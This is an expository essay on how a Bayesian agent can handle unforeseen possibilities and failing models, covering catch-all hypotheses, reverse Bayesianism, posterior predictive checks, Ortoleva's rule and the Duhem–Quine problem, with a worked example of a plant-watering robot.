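If a robot starts with a credence of one in a million that its sensor is broken, it needs only four dry readings to think that the sensor probably is. If it starts at zero, it will trust the sensor forever, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times anything is zero. This is the reason for Cromwell's rule, the advice never to give a possibility a credence of zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland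 to consider that it might be mistaken.

The advice to give every possibility a nonzero probability is easy to follow when the possibilities are few and known. An agent that spreads its credence evenly over every possible bias of a coin cannot follow it, because each exact bias then has probability zero. An agent also cannot set aside credence for a specific hypothesis it has never thought of.

### Fallback beliefs

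Bayes' rule gave an answer in the last row of the table because the dry reading still had a probability of 0.02. It gives no answer when the observation had a probability of zero. Game theorists met this problem early, because a player needs some idea of what to do after an opponent makes a move she was certain the opponent would not make.

The economist Roger Myerson's solution was the *conditional probability system*. The agent has credences P(· | E) for every event E that is not logically impossible, including events with a probability of zero. Each set of credences gives E itself a probability of 1. They also have to fit together: if G is part of F and F is part of E, then

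P(G | E) = P(G | F) × P(F | E)

When P(F | E) is above zero, this equation is Bayes' rule. When P(F | E) is zero, both sides are zero whatever P(G | F) is, so the agent's opinion given F is independent of its opinion given E.

Dominiak and colleagues prove that every such system is equivalent to a ranked series of fallback credences, which they call *ordered surprises*. The series starts with the agent's initial credences. The first fallback is what the agent would believe if it learned that one of the states with zero initial credence was true. The next is defined the same way for the states that still have zero credence, and so on until no states remain. The series resembles an AGM plausibility ordering with probabilities at each level.

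In the coin example, the first fallback gives probability 7/8 to the coin landing on its ordinary edge and 1/8 to it landing on a worn edge. The second gives 1/2 to each of two marked spots. Suppose the agent learns that the coin landed on either the worn edge or one of the spots. The first fallback gave this event a probability of 1/8, so the agent uses that fallback and becomes certain of the worn edge. The second fallback made the event certain, but the agent ignores it, and would do so even if the first had given the event a probability of one in a billion. Under Ortoleva's rule, the agent also considers how probable each fallback made the event.

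The model assumes that the agent already has all its fallbacks, and it places no limit on what they contain. It also doesn't help the robot in the last row of the table. The agent switches from its initial credences to a fallback only when they give an observation a probability of exactly zero. A hundred dry readings in a row still have a tiny positive probability if the sensor works, so the robot never reaches a fallback in which the sensor might be broken.

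### Leaving room for "something else"

Neither Cromwell's rule nor a series of fallbacks covers possibilities that the agent has never considered. Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that an agent's hypotheses should include a *catch-all*, which is true if none of the others is. For example, after a dry reading the robot might give 0.6 to a sensor fault, 0.3 to a valve fault and 0.1 to "something else". When the gardener mentions that soil can repel water, the robot takes this new hypothesis out of the catch-all, perhaps giving it 0.06 and leaving 0.04 for whatever remains. Its other credences and the total space of possibilities stay the same, because the robot has only described part of that space more finely.

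The catch-all is hard to use with evidence. Suppose the robot makes a further observation that has a probability of 0.2 given a sensor fault and 0.1 given a valve fault. To conditionalize, it also needs the probability of the observation given "something else", but that hypothesis is too vague to determine it. The robot's credence in a sensor fault rises to 0.77 if that probability is 0.05, but falls to 0.50 if it is 0.9.

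*The "catch-all" factor* (Barnard, 2015) includes an exchange between statisticians on this point. Barnard objected that a hypothesis is useful only if it is definite enough to give probabilities for the data. Lindley replied that a Bayesian's conclusions hold among the hypotheses suggested so far, and that if someone comes up with a brilliant new one, "well of course we bring it in". Bartlett answered that this would be inconsistent. Lindley's reply holds for comparisons between named hypotheses. In the example, a sensor fault is four times as probable as a valve fault whichever figure the robot uses for the catch-all. But the robot also has to decide whether to order a new sensor, and that decision depends on the overall probability of a sensor fault, which changes with the catch-all figure.

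Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can even make sense of a catch-all such as "none of the above", because it means every possibility not on the list, and the agent has no access to the full set of possibilities. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that an agent can know a good deal about a proposition without being able to say what would make it true. She imagines someone who receives a wrapped book from a lover of experimental literature. The recipient has thought only of novels and poetry, but has good reason to expect something else. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed has reason to give high credence to theories nobody has yet formulated. De Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to assess, and that Bayesians do not give those up.

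Her examples show that an agent can have evidence about how much credence to give its catch-all. They are less help in judging how probable the catch-all makes a particular reading, which is where the robot got stuck. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid both questions by giving the catch-all no definite credence. However, *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that their proposal loses a standard Bayesian guarantee of approaching the true hypothesis, and offers a version that keeps a form of that guarantee.

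### Keeping the old ratios

An agent can also do without a catch-all and make room for a new hypothesis when it arrives. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the agent take credence from its old possibilities in proportion to what each had. For any two old possibilities A and B with positive credence:

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

Suppose the robot's credences are 2/3 for a sensor fault and 1/3 for a valve fault, leaving no probability for any other hypothesis. If it then gives the soil hypothesis 0.1, the others become 0.6 and 0.3. If it gives the soil hypothesis 0.4, they become 0.4 and 0.2. The sensor fault stays twice as probable as the valve fault either way. This rule is called reverse Bayesianism because it reverses conditionalization. If the robot later rules out the soil hypothesis, conditionalizing returns it to its old credences.

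| Method | Stage | Sensor | Valve | Soil | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch-all | Before | 0.6 | 0.3 | – | 0.1 |
| Catch-all | After | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Reverse Bayesianism | Before | 0.67 | 0.33 | – | – |
| Reverse Bayesianism | After | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. In their model, a state of the world specifies the outcome each available act would have. If the robot can water or wait, and the bed can end up wet or dry, there are four states. If the robot discovers a third outcome, such as a flooded bed, there are nine. If it discovers a third act instead, such as mulching, there are eight, because each old state splits in two. For new outcomes, their main assumption is that a discovery does not change the agent's preference between two acts that differ only in the old states. Anyone who accepts this, along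 with the usual axioms of expected utility, must keep the old ratios.

The rule also covers possibilities that an agent had considered and given zero credence. For instance, Newtonian physicists could describe light from a moving flashlight travelling no faster than light from a stationary one, but they thought it was impossible. Under the rule, when they learned that it was possible, they should have shifted credence to it from every other possibility, in proportion to the credence each had. The robot with unlimited trust in its sensor could recover in this way, but it would first have to accept that the sensor can break, and the theory has no account of what should persuade it.

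The theory also doesn't determine how much credence a new hypothesis should get. Karni and Vierø respond that the standard Bayesian theory doesn't determine the prior either. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty and colleagues, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the choice. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to discoveries that also rule out some of the old states.

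Critics have mostly attacked the requirement that the ratios between probabilities stay fixed. Anna Mahtani describes a guest who hears someone singing in the shower of a shared flat. The guest assigns probability one half to the singer being the landlord and one half to it being Bob, the only tenant she has thought of, so she also assigns one half to it being "a tenant". She then realizes there may be a second tenant. If all the ratios stay fixed, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, so the second tenant gets probability zero. Karni and Vierø's own version avoids this problem because it compares only the most specific possibilities, and "a tenant" is not one of them. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds that a theory must describe how the agent's possibilities change before it can specify how credences should extend to the new ones.

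Two other cases are harder to answer. Pettigrew considers someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics and assigns a probability of one third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. He then learns that there are two kinds of liberal. He might reasonably move to one quarter for each of the four positions, as he would have done had he known about them from the start. "Liberal" would then be twice as probable as "centrist", rather than equally probable. Steele and Stefánsson describe a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house after she said she would be working late. He is convinced that they are having an affair, until someone suggests that they may be planning his surprise party. A party would also explain what he saw, so an affair becomes less probable relative to an innocent friendship.

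A defender of the rule can split such cases into two steps, where the agent first adds the new possibility without changing the ratios and then learns something that changes them. Piermont similarly argues that if an observer measures credences only afterwards, they may reflect ordinary updating as well as the new idea. The patient in his example learned of two variants of a disease and, at the same time, that he did not have one of them. In the surprise-party case, though, the man observes nothing new in the second step, and Steele and Stefánsson call that step unmotivated. They accept the rule when the new possibility doesn't affect the relative probabilities of the old ones. The rule is therefore a reasonable default for the robot's soil hypothesis, provided repellent soil is no more likely to accompany one fault than the other.

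Pettigrew also tested whether the arguments for conditionalization could support any rule for new possibilities. An agent can plan how to respond to a dry reading, but it cannot plan how to respond to the idea of water-repellent soil before it has that idea. Its prior also doesn't specify which ideas will occur to it, so it cannot calculate which plan has the best expected result. The argument from plans therefore places no constraint on the agent's new credences. Other arguments require the agent to keep its credences when an old possibility splits into finer ones, as with the two kinds of liberal. Pettigrew thinks this requirement is too strict.

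He does find one reason to move some credence to a new possibility. Suppose someone has a credence of one third in each of Jan being liberal, centrist and conservative. He will pay £1 for each of three bets that return £3 if Jan has the named view. If Jan has one of those views, the bettor breaks even. If she turns out to be a leftist, which he had not considered, he loses £3, and he can never gain. Seeing this gives the bettor grounds to abandon his old credences about Jan's politics, but not those about unrelated matters, such as what he had for breakfast.

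Pettigrew concludes that a prior has authority only while the agent continues to see the world through it, and that a new idea can make the agent stop doing so. Schipper (2025) models something similar with an agent that has several priors and acts on the one it trusts most. A new idea can change which prior the agent trusts most, even if the agent updates each of them by reverse Bayesianism. Pettigrew, however, thinks no norm governs when a prior should lose its authority.

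## Testing the model and replacing it when it fails

On the third view, an agent is no longer bound by a prior that fails a test. Conditionalization cannot provide the test, because it only redistributes credence among hypotheses the agent already has. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, describes a man who watches a series of coin tosses. His prior covers every possible bias of the coin but treats the tosses as independent of one another. The coin keeps alternating between heads and tails. The longer this goes on, the more certain he becomes that the coin is fair and that heads and tails are equally likely on the next toss, even though the pattern makes the next toss easy to predict.

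His model is *misspecified*, meaning that its hypothesis space does not contain the truth. A Bayesian can advise him to give alternating coins some credence from the start, but he would also have to include every other pattern that could ever make him doubt that the tosses are independent. Weinstein compares him to a chess player who has to choose a complete strategy before the first move.

### Comparing the data with what the model would produce

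Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that good Bayesian statisticians do not work the way Bayesian philosophy describes, which is to list the candidate models, compute the probability of each given the data, and stop there. They argue that every model used in the social sciences is false, so there is little point in asking which one is probably true. They liken the scientist to a principal and the Bayesian calculation to an agent working for her. Because the calculation assumes that one of its hypotheses is exactly right, and the scientist does not believe this, she has to check its results from outside the calculation.

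When the model is false, conditionalization tends to concentrate credence on whichever hypotheses make the data as a whole most probable. Those hypotheses may be close to or far from the truth about the quantity the scientist cares about. Gelman and Shalizi do not think a catch-all hypothesis solves this problem, because adding one could change the results substantially.

They recommend a *posterior predictive check*, which is a kind of *model check*: a test of whether the data look like data the model would produce, made without naming a rival model. The analyst first conditionalizes on the data y in the usual way. She then uses the updated model to simulate many new data sets of the same size, y_rep, and compares them with the real one. If θ stands for the unknown quantities in the model, the simulated data have the distribution

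p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

In words, she averages the predictions of all the values of θ, weighting each by its credence after seeing the data. To quantify the comparison, she chooses a test quantity T that would be large if the model failed in some way she cares about. She then computes the proportion of simulated datasets whose T is at least as large as that of the real data, which statisticians call a *Bayesian p-value*. A very small p-value means that the real data would be surprising if the model were true.

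### Five dry readings in a row

Suppose the plant robot's model fixes the chance of a dry reading after watering at 5 percent, independently each time. In 20 waterings, the robot gets five dry readings. Under the model, the probability of five or more dry readings is about 0.003, so the robot has good reason to doubt the model.

An obvious repair is to let the robot learn the rate. If it starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after five dry readings in 20 it expects about 27 percent of future readings to be dry. Data simulated from the new model contain five or more dry readings 61 percent of the time, so the observed count is no longer surprising.

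But the five dry readings came one after another, and the new model still treats readings as independent. Among simulated series that also have five dry readings, every arrangement of them is equally probable. The five are together in only 16 of the 15,504 arrangements, so the probability is about 0.001. The new model fails this check, which suggests that something that causes dry readings, such as a jammed valve, lasts from one watering to the next.

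The robot could now give its model two rates of dry readings, one for after a wet reading and one for after a dry one. If the five dry readings came in the middle of the series, it would put the chance of a dry reading at 12.5 percent after a wet one and 71 percent after a dry one. The model with a single rate gives 27 percent in both cases, so a robot using it would overestimate the chance of a dry reading when the valve is working and underestimate it when the valve has jammed.

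The result of a check depends a good deal on the test quantity. If the robot compares the longest dry run in all the simulated series, including those with more than five dry readings, the probability of a run of five or more is about 0.04 instead of 0.001. *Checking the asumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking* uses the number of switches between the two outcomes. Too few switches suggest that the outcomes are not independent.

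Passing a check can also be very weak evidence for a model. The repaired model was almost certain to pass the check on the count, because the robot had used that same count to set the rate. Gelman and Shalizi adopt the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of *severity*, which holds that passing a test supports a model only if the model would probably have failed had it been wrong. They acknowledge that statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive checks are too easy to pass. A harder test compares the model's predictions with completely new observations, which *BDA lecture 8a* lists as external validation.

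### What a failed check is for

Gelman and Shalizi already believe their models are false, so they run checks to learn how a model fails and then improve it. Gelman similarly distinguishes checking a model from testing a hypothesis in order to reject it in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014).

One of their examples comes from a study of income and voting in the United States. Gelman and his colleagues began with a model in which some states were more Republican than others, but income had the same effect on a person's vote in every state. When they plotted the survey data against the model, its curves did not fit. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found that the gap in voting between rich and poor people was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

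In another study, Gelman and King assumed that redrawing a state's electoral districts would shift the advantage toward one party by a constant amount. A graph showed that this was wrong, although they had no alternative in mind when they drew it. In their next model, redrawing districts mainly reduced the advantage of whichever party had one. The researchers learned more from these failures than from any estimate from the original models.

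Gelman and Shalizi give two reasons for not simply comparing the probabilities of the old and new models, as a Bayesian might. Someone has to think of the new model first, and these probabilities can depend heavily on details that make almost no difference to anything else. For example, the robot's five dry readings in 20 are about 21 times as probable under the model that learns the rate as under the model that fixes it at 5 percent. If the robot had started by considering only rates up to 0.5, they would be about 42 times as probable, but its estimate of the rate would still be about 0.27. When two models both seem plausible, Gelman and Shalizi prefer to build a larger one that contains both as special cases.

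Scientists can tell that a theory is failing before they have a replacement. At the start of the twentieth century, before relativity and quantum mechanics were developed, physicists knew about the anomalies in Mercury's orbit and the photoelectric effect, and it was clear that Newtonian physics had to be modified. An agent without a replacement still has to act on some model, and a failed check can at least show which of that model's predictions to distrust.

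### Can a Bayesian do the checking?

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that analysts should check their models but objects to doing it with p-values. He generated 50 data points from a curve, with a few outliers, and fitted a straight line to them. The curvature is easy to see on a graph. He then defined a measure of curvature that compares the two end points with the two middle ones, and got a p-value of 0.116, which would not normally count against the straight line. When he added a curvature term to the model and estimated it by conditionalization, he got 0.23, with a 95 percent interval from 0.20 to 0.26, which is well above zero and so clearly supports a curve.

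Kruschke then produced the opposite error, rejecting a model that had the right form. Looking at the residuals of the curved model, he noticed what might be a twist in the outliers and defined a test quantity to measure it. The p-value was 0.032, low enough by the usual standard to reject the model, even though its form was exactly the one that had generated the data. He concludes that an analyst who wants to reject a model can keep trying test quantities until one gives a low enough p-value. He recommends that the analyst turn any pattern she notices into an explicit hypothesis, add it to the model, and assess it with Bayes' rule.

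Kruschke's examples give good reason to distrust a single p-value, especially when the analyst chose the test quantity after seeing the data. They are a weaker argument against checking a model without a rival, because his own procedure also begins with someone noticing that the data don't seem to fit the model. He suggests that this step may be Bayesian too, since some psychologists describe perception as inference from a large store of familiar patterns. Even if they are right, those patterns are in the analyst's head, not in the prior of the model she is testing.

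Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, also accept that checking is necessary but want to keep Bayesian confirmation at the center of inference. Their humble Bayesian computes the probabilities of her hypotheses and then asks whether her models are good enough for those results to support conclusions about the world. They disagree with Gelman and Shalizi, who regard a prior as a testable part of the model that helps keep estimates stable and need not express anyone's beliefs. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, report the objection that this view makes a failed check less informative, because a mismatch with the simulated data doesn't refute anyone's beliefs if nobody believed the assumptions behind the simulation.

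In their rejoinder, Gelman and Shalizi also ask how an artificial intelligence could carry out such checks. They expect a program to handle the inference easily, and they can just about imagine it building larger models out of standard parts. But they do not see how it would recognize a discrepancy without a little person inside to look at the graphs. The robot's designers could give it a list of test quantities, such as the number of dry readings and the longest run. It would then miss any pattern the list did not cover, much as a Bayesian robot misses any hypothesis its prior leaves out. However, a list of test quantities can be much shorter than a list of hypotheses, because the check on runs would expose a jammed valve, a loose wire, or any other lasting fault, including faults nobody had thought of.

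Mayo (2013), commenting on the original paper in *The error-statistical philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, also points out that Gelman and Shalizi have no rule for deciding when a discrepancy is large enough to matter, or what to do when it is. They concede the point and add that they struggle with it in their own applied work.

### Ortoleva's rule

Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, offers a definite rule for both decisions. He intended it partly as a description of people, who often seem to overreact to unexpected news. The agent has several candidate priors, a weight for each, and a threshold between 0 and 1. It proceeds as follows:

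1. Adopt the candidate with the highest weight and act on it alone.
2. When an event occurs, look up the probability that the adopted prior gave it.
3. If that probability was above the threshold, keep the prior and conditionalize on the event.
4. If it was at or below the threshold, go back to all the candidates. Multiply each one's weight by the probability it gave the event, adopt the candidate with the highest result, and conditionalize that prior on the event.

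Suppose the robot has two candidate models, one in which the pipe is clear and one in which it is clogging, and a threshold of 0.05. It then gets a dry reading.

| | Clear pipe | Clogging pipe |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the reading | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a dry reading | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Weight × probability | 0.018 | 0.05 |
| Weight after the reading | 0.26 | 0.74 |

The robot had been acting as if the pipe was clear. A dry reading had a probability of only 0.02 on that prior, which is below the threshold, so the robot reweighs its candidates and switches completely to the hypothesis that the pipe is clogging. An ordinary Bayesian with the same weights would average the predictions of both candidates throughout, and the dry reading would raise its credence in the clogging pipe from 0.1 to 0.74. If readings are independent given the state of the pipe, Ortoleva's robot raises its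 credence that the next reading will be dry from 0.02 to 0.5, while the Bayesian raises its own from 0.07 to 0.37.

The robot does not always switch when an observation's probability falls below the threshold. If the clogging pipe had given a dry reading a probability of only 0.1, the products would have been 0.018 and 0.01, and the robot would have kept its old prior. The rule can also make an agent slow to switch. Suppose a dry reading had a probability of 0.055 with a clear pipe and 1 with a clogging one. A Bayesian would then assign the clogging pipe a credence of 0.67, but Ortoleva's robot would keep treating the pipe as clear, because 0.055 is just above its threshold.

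An agent with several priors may still have reason to act on only one at a time. Ortoleva gives the example of an investor who could estimate every economic model she can think of and average their forecasts. That takes a lot of work, so she may prefer to use the most plausible model and look at the rest only after a shock such as a financial crisis. He adds that simpler theories can predict better, because complicated ones tend to fit noise in the data.

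However, Ortoleva's agent can only switch to a candidate model it already has. If all its candidates are bad, it adopts the least bad one. A posterior predictive check could show that this model also fails. Gelman and Shalizi mention a cruder policy of keeping a model until its accumulated error gets too big, then picking another at random. They say this could work surprisingly well in some circumstances.

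### The axioms behind the rule

Ortoleva derives the rule from three requirements on how an agent chooses between acts.

- *Well-behaved preferences.* Before and after any news, the agent maximizes expected utility, and news does not change how much it values each outcome.
- *Consequentialism.* The agent believes the news. If two acts differ only in possibilities that the news has ruled out, it is indifferent between them.
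- *Dynamic Coherence.* The agent's reactions to news do not go around in circles. Suppose that learning of a dry reading would make it certain that the pipe had clogged, and that learning of a clogged pipe would make it certain of a dry reading. It must then have the same preferences after either piece of news. The same holds for the first and last items in longer loops.

Dynamic Coherence replaces dynamic consistency, which would force the agent to use Bayes' rule for every event it had thought possible. Ortoleva proves that an agent meets the three requirements if and only if its choices fit his rule for some set of weights and some threshold. If the agent is also dynamically consistent, the threshold can be zero. The agent then follows Bayes' rule whenever that rule applies and changes its prior only after events it had given zero probability, like an agent with a ranked series of fallback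 credences.

Weinstein objects that these requirements rule out very little. If an agent always gives some credence to every state its information allows, it can become certain of something only when the news entails it. Every event in a loop must then be the same event, so Dynamic Coherence adds no constraint. The threshold can also be any number below 1. The axioms therefore do not show that an agent should switch as rarely or as sensibly as the robot in the example. How often and how sensibly an agent switches depends on the candidates, weights and threshold its designers give it.

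How often the robot reconsiders its prior also depends on how its designers describe the events. Suppose the robot correctly believes that each reading has a 5 percent chance of being dry, and it treats 20 readings as a single event. Any particular series with one dry reading has a probability of only 0.019, although the robot should expect one dry reading in 20. With a threshold of 0.05, it would reconsider its prior after every series except one with no dry readings, or 64 percent of the time. If it considered only the number of dry readings, a single one would have a probability of 0.38, and the robot would keep its prior. The designers therefore have to choose what to count as an event, as a statistician has to choose a test quantity.

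### What switching costs

An agent that departs from Bayes' rule in a predictable way is open to a Dutch book. Suppose a bookmaker knows that Ortoleva's robot will raise its credence in a second dry reading from 0.02 to 0.5 if the first reading is dry. The bookmaker can arrange the same three kinds of bet as in the example with S and T. The robot sells a $100 bet on the second reading for $2 and, if the first reading is dry, buys it back for $50. With a side bet of 96 cents on the first reading, the robot loses 96 cents whatever the readings are.

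That loss is small for bets on this scale, and Weinstein proves that it has to be. Let α be the agent's initial credence that it will ever switch, and let L be the most it can lose on the bets it makes after switching. Then no Dutch book can guarantee a loss greater than α × L. By the agent's initial credences, none of the bets it accepts before a switch has a negative expected value. Only the later bets can, and the agent makes those only if it switches, so the expected loss on the whole set is at most α × L. A guaranteed loss cannot exceed the expected loss. In the robot's case, α is 0.02 and L is $50, so the limit is $1. In Weinstein's own example, α is 0.05 and L is $100, so the limit is $5.

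The result considerably weakens the Dutch book argument. An agent that never abandons its model avoids these small sure losses, but it may lose far more by betting on a false model for years. Weinstein's limit does not cover these larger losses, because they do not come from inconsistency. Switching models is meant to reduce them.

The limit is low only if switches are rare over the agent's whole life, and a threshold for each event does not ensure that. If the robot would switch after any dry reading, and its first model implies a 2 percent chance of one at each watering, then it starts out 87 percent confident that it will switch at some point in 100 waterings. Statisticians face the same problem when they run many tests on the same data. Where to set the threshold also depends on how much harm delays and false alarms do.

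Weinstein proposes that the agent plan its switches ahead. Whenever it begins to suspect a pattern, it specifies which future observations would make it change its model and notes how probable its current model makes them. If these probabilities add up to less than 5 percent, the overall chance of switching also stays below 5 percent if that model is correct, even though the agent never listed all its possible suspicions at the start. The robot that noticed five dry readings in a row could decide to replace its model if another such run occurred in the next 20 waterings, but it could not count the first run as a planned test. This also answers part of Kruschke's complaint, because an agent that has to choose its test in advance cannot keep trying new ones until it gets the answer it wants.

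### Model checking in computer science

Engineers also decide in advance which observations would overturn an assumption, but "model checking" has a different meaning in computer science. A model checker is a program that takes a description of a system, usually with a finite number of states, and a requirement written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. For the robot, the requirement might be G(signal → F wet), which means that whenever the robot sends the signal, the soil will eventually be wet. The program checks every course of events that the description allows, and either proves that the requirement always holds or produces a case in which it fails. If the description allows the valve to jam, the program will find such a case, so the engineers may add the assumption that the valve opens whenever the robot signals. The proof then holds only as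 long as the valve does open, and it does not show how likely that is. Engineers can therefore add a *run-time monitor*, which watches the system in operation and reports when an assumption breaks. The monitor can use only what it observes, and it needs a deadline, because no finite wait can show that the soil will never be wet. With a deadline of one hour, a monitor that has a flow meter on the valve can report that the valve did not open, while one that has only the soil sensor can report that some assumption has failed, but not which one.

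## Which assumption should take the blame

When a monitor reports only that some assumption has failed, engineers face a problem that the physicist Pierre Duhem described in the early twentieth century. A physicist cannot test a hypothesis on its own, because she needs further assumptions to derive a prediction from it, such as that her instruments work. Philosophers call these *auxiliary assumptions*. If a belief h and an auxiliary assumption a together imply a prediction that fails, at least one of them is false, but logic does not determine which, as with the robot's valve and sensor. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all beliefs, even those of mathematics and logic, in what is now called the Duhem–Quine thesis. He held that we test our beliefs against experience as a group, so an agent has a good deal of freedom in choosing which to change.

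*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) illustrates the problem with two cases from astronomy. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams independently kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew of every planet. They calculated that an unseen planet could explain the irregularities, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier tried the same thing when Mercury's orbit disagreed with Newton's theory, and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, but it did not exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's replaced it.

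### Dividing the blame

A Bayesian agent can lower its credence in both beliefs, whereas an AGM agent gives up the less entrenched one. Suppose a Bayesian agent has credence p in h and q in a, and treats them as independent. It then observes something that is impossible if both are true and equally probable in every other case.

| Belief h | Auxiliary a | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
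| True | True | pq | 0 |
| True | False | p(1 − q) | p(1 − q) / (1 − pq) |
| False | True | (1 − p)q | (1 − p)q / (1 − pq) |
| False | False | (1 − p)(1 − q) | (1 − p)(1 − q) / (1 − pq) |

Conditionalization removes the first row and divides the others by their total, 1 − pq. Only one of the remaining rows has h true, so the new credence in h is

P(h | observation) = p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose the plant robot is 90 percent sure that its valve works, but the sensor still reads dry after the robot sends the signal. How much the robot should now doubt the valve depends on how much it trusted the sensor.

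| Credence in the sensor before | Credence in the valve after | Credence in the sensor after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.66 |

The robot hardly changes its mind about the valve if the sensor is doubtful, but if the sensor is good, it concludes that the valve has probably failed, even though it was just as sure of the valve beforehand. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, where the observation multiplies the odds on h by 1 − q. The odds that the valve works start at 9 to 1 and fall to 4.5 to 1 with the doubtful sensor and 0.45 to 1 with the good one.

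Michael Strevens derived a slightly more general version of this formula, in which h and a need not be independent. His paper *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the Duhem–Quine problem has no solution. In his own solution, the observation affects h only by showing that h and a are not both true.

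That condition often fails. Suppose a broken sensor can stick anywhere on its scale and shows "dry" only one time in ten, so a broken sensor is a poor explanation of a dry reading. If the robot's credence in the sensor was 0.5, its credence in the valve falls to 0.45 instead of 0.82. Blaming an auxiliary assumption protects a belief only to the extent that the assumption's failure would explain the observation.

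### When resisting evidence is reasonable

Gershman uses this analysis to argue that people who keep a belief despite contrary evidence are not necessarily reasoning badly. They may be confident in the belief and less sure of an auxiliary whose failure would explain the evidence. For that explanation to work well, the person's theories must be *sparse*, so that only a few auxiliaries are probable, and *deterministic*, so that each one predicts its effects with near certainty. He cites evidence that people think this way. In one experiment, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it.

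He applies the account to a wide range of findings:

- *Polarization.* Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Both groups became more confident of their original view. That can be rational if readers suspect researchers of bias, because an unwelcome study then mainly raises their suspicion.
- *Optimism.* People who received feedback on their intelligence or looks updated properly on good news and discounted bad news. Someone who already thinks well of herself has reason to suspect that a harsh judge is unfair.
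- *Stereotypes.* People revise a stereotype less when a few individuals contradict it strongly than when many contradict it a little, since they can treat the few as exceptions.
- *Fear.* A rat that has learned to expect a shock after a tone loses its fear slowly when the shocks stop, and the fear can return a month later. The rat may be treating the tones without shocks as a special case.

Most of these findings predate the explanation, but one experiment tested it more directly. Participants played prospectors choosing between two mines. In one condition they knew that a tycoon would sometimes replace a mine's contents with gold, and in another that a bandit would sometimes replace them with rocks, but they never knew when. Rocks are more informative about the mine in the first condition, because the tycoon never supplies them. As the explanation predicts, participants learned more from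 bad outcomes with the tycoon than with the bandit.

Gershman cautions that motivated reasoning, in which people believe what they would like to be true, can explain many of the same findings. A proper test would measure people's hypotheses and priors separately and then check how they update, and he knew of no systematic study that had done so.

People readily invent auxiliaries. *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* (Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado, 2024) reports a repeat of an unpublished study by Kahneman and Tversky. The 119 participants read a sketch of Tom W., an orderly and self-centered student with little sympathy for others, and then learned that he was training to teach disabled children. To explain this, 75 percent supplied a new fact or connection, for example that Tom had had a hard time growing up and wanted to help others. Only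 8 percent questioned the sketch, although the researchers had told them that it came from tests of uncertain validity. In a scenario about physical evidence, 60 percent questioned the original report. Under the formula, the sketch would have taken more of the blame, since participants had most reason to doubt it. However, the researchers had asked for a theory relating the two pieces of information, which may have encouraged people to look for a connection.

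Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager studied the same process in politics in *A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election*. They surveyed 1,642 Americans while officials were still counting votes, and asked how they would react to hypothetical results. Participants' belief in fraud rose when their preferred candidate lost and fell when he won. Olson's *Debunking False Beliefs Requires Tackling Belief Systems* (2023) reports that about a third of participants attributed a loss almost entirely to fraud. Here h is "my candidate got more votes" and a is "the count was honest". For someone who already doubts a, an official result is weak evidence against h. Wager therefore recommends addressing the belief about fraud first.

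### Can an agent always find something else to blame?

Even if an agent can always reject another auxiliary to save a hypothesis h, Gershman argues that a new excuse helps only if it was reasonably probable beforehand. The odds version of the formula shows how repeated failures lower the credence in h. Suppose an agent starts with a credence of 0.9 in h, and five predictions fail, each depending on a different and independent auxiliary with a credence of 0.5. Each failure halves the odds of h, and the agent ends with a credence of 0.22 in h. If each auxiliary had a credence of 0.95, two failures would lower the credence in h to 0.02.

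An agent that can blame the same auxiliary for every failed prediction loses confidence in the hypothesis h only once. If all its evidence comes through one source in which it had a credence of 0.5, the first failure lowers its credence in h to 0.82. Later failures leave it there because they rule out only what the first already ruled out. The main danger is therefore a single auxiliary that covers all the evidence. Gershman gives the example of campaigns that attack the news media or climate science as a whole instead of disputing particular reports. Some language models similarly dismiss evidence as fake.

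Conspiracy theorists use both kinds of defense. Their general belief that the authorities lie lets them dismiss much of the evidence at once, but they still need separate excuses for the details. Gershman notes that people who deny the Holocaust have to explain why Europe's Jewish population fell by six million. If they say that the missing people emigrated, they have to explain why immigration records do not show it. Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, argue that protecting a core belief in this way can be rational at each step. In their view, the believer's fault is that her beliefs never settle, over the long run, into a stable and well-confirmed network. An outsider can criticize her for this, but she may not notice the problem herself, since she can regard each new excuse as a discovery.

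### Legitimate and ad hoc auxiliaries

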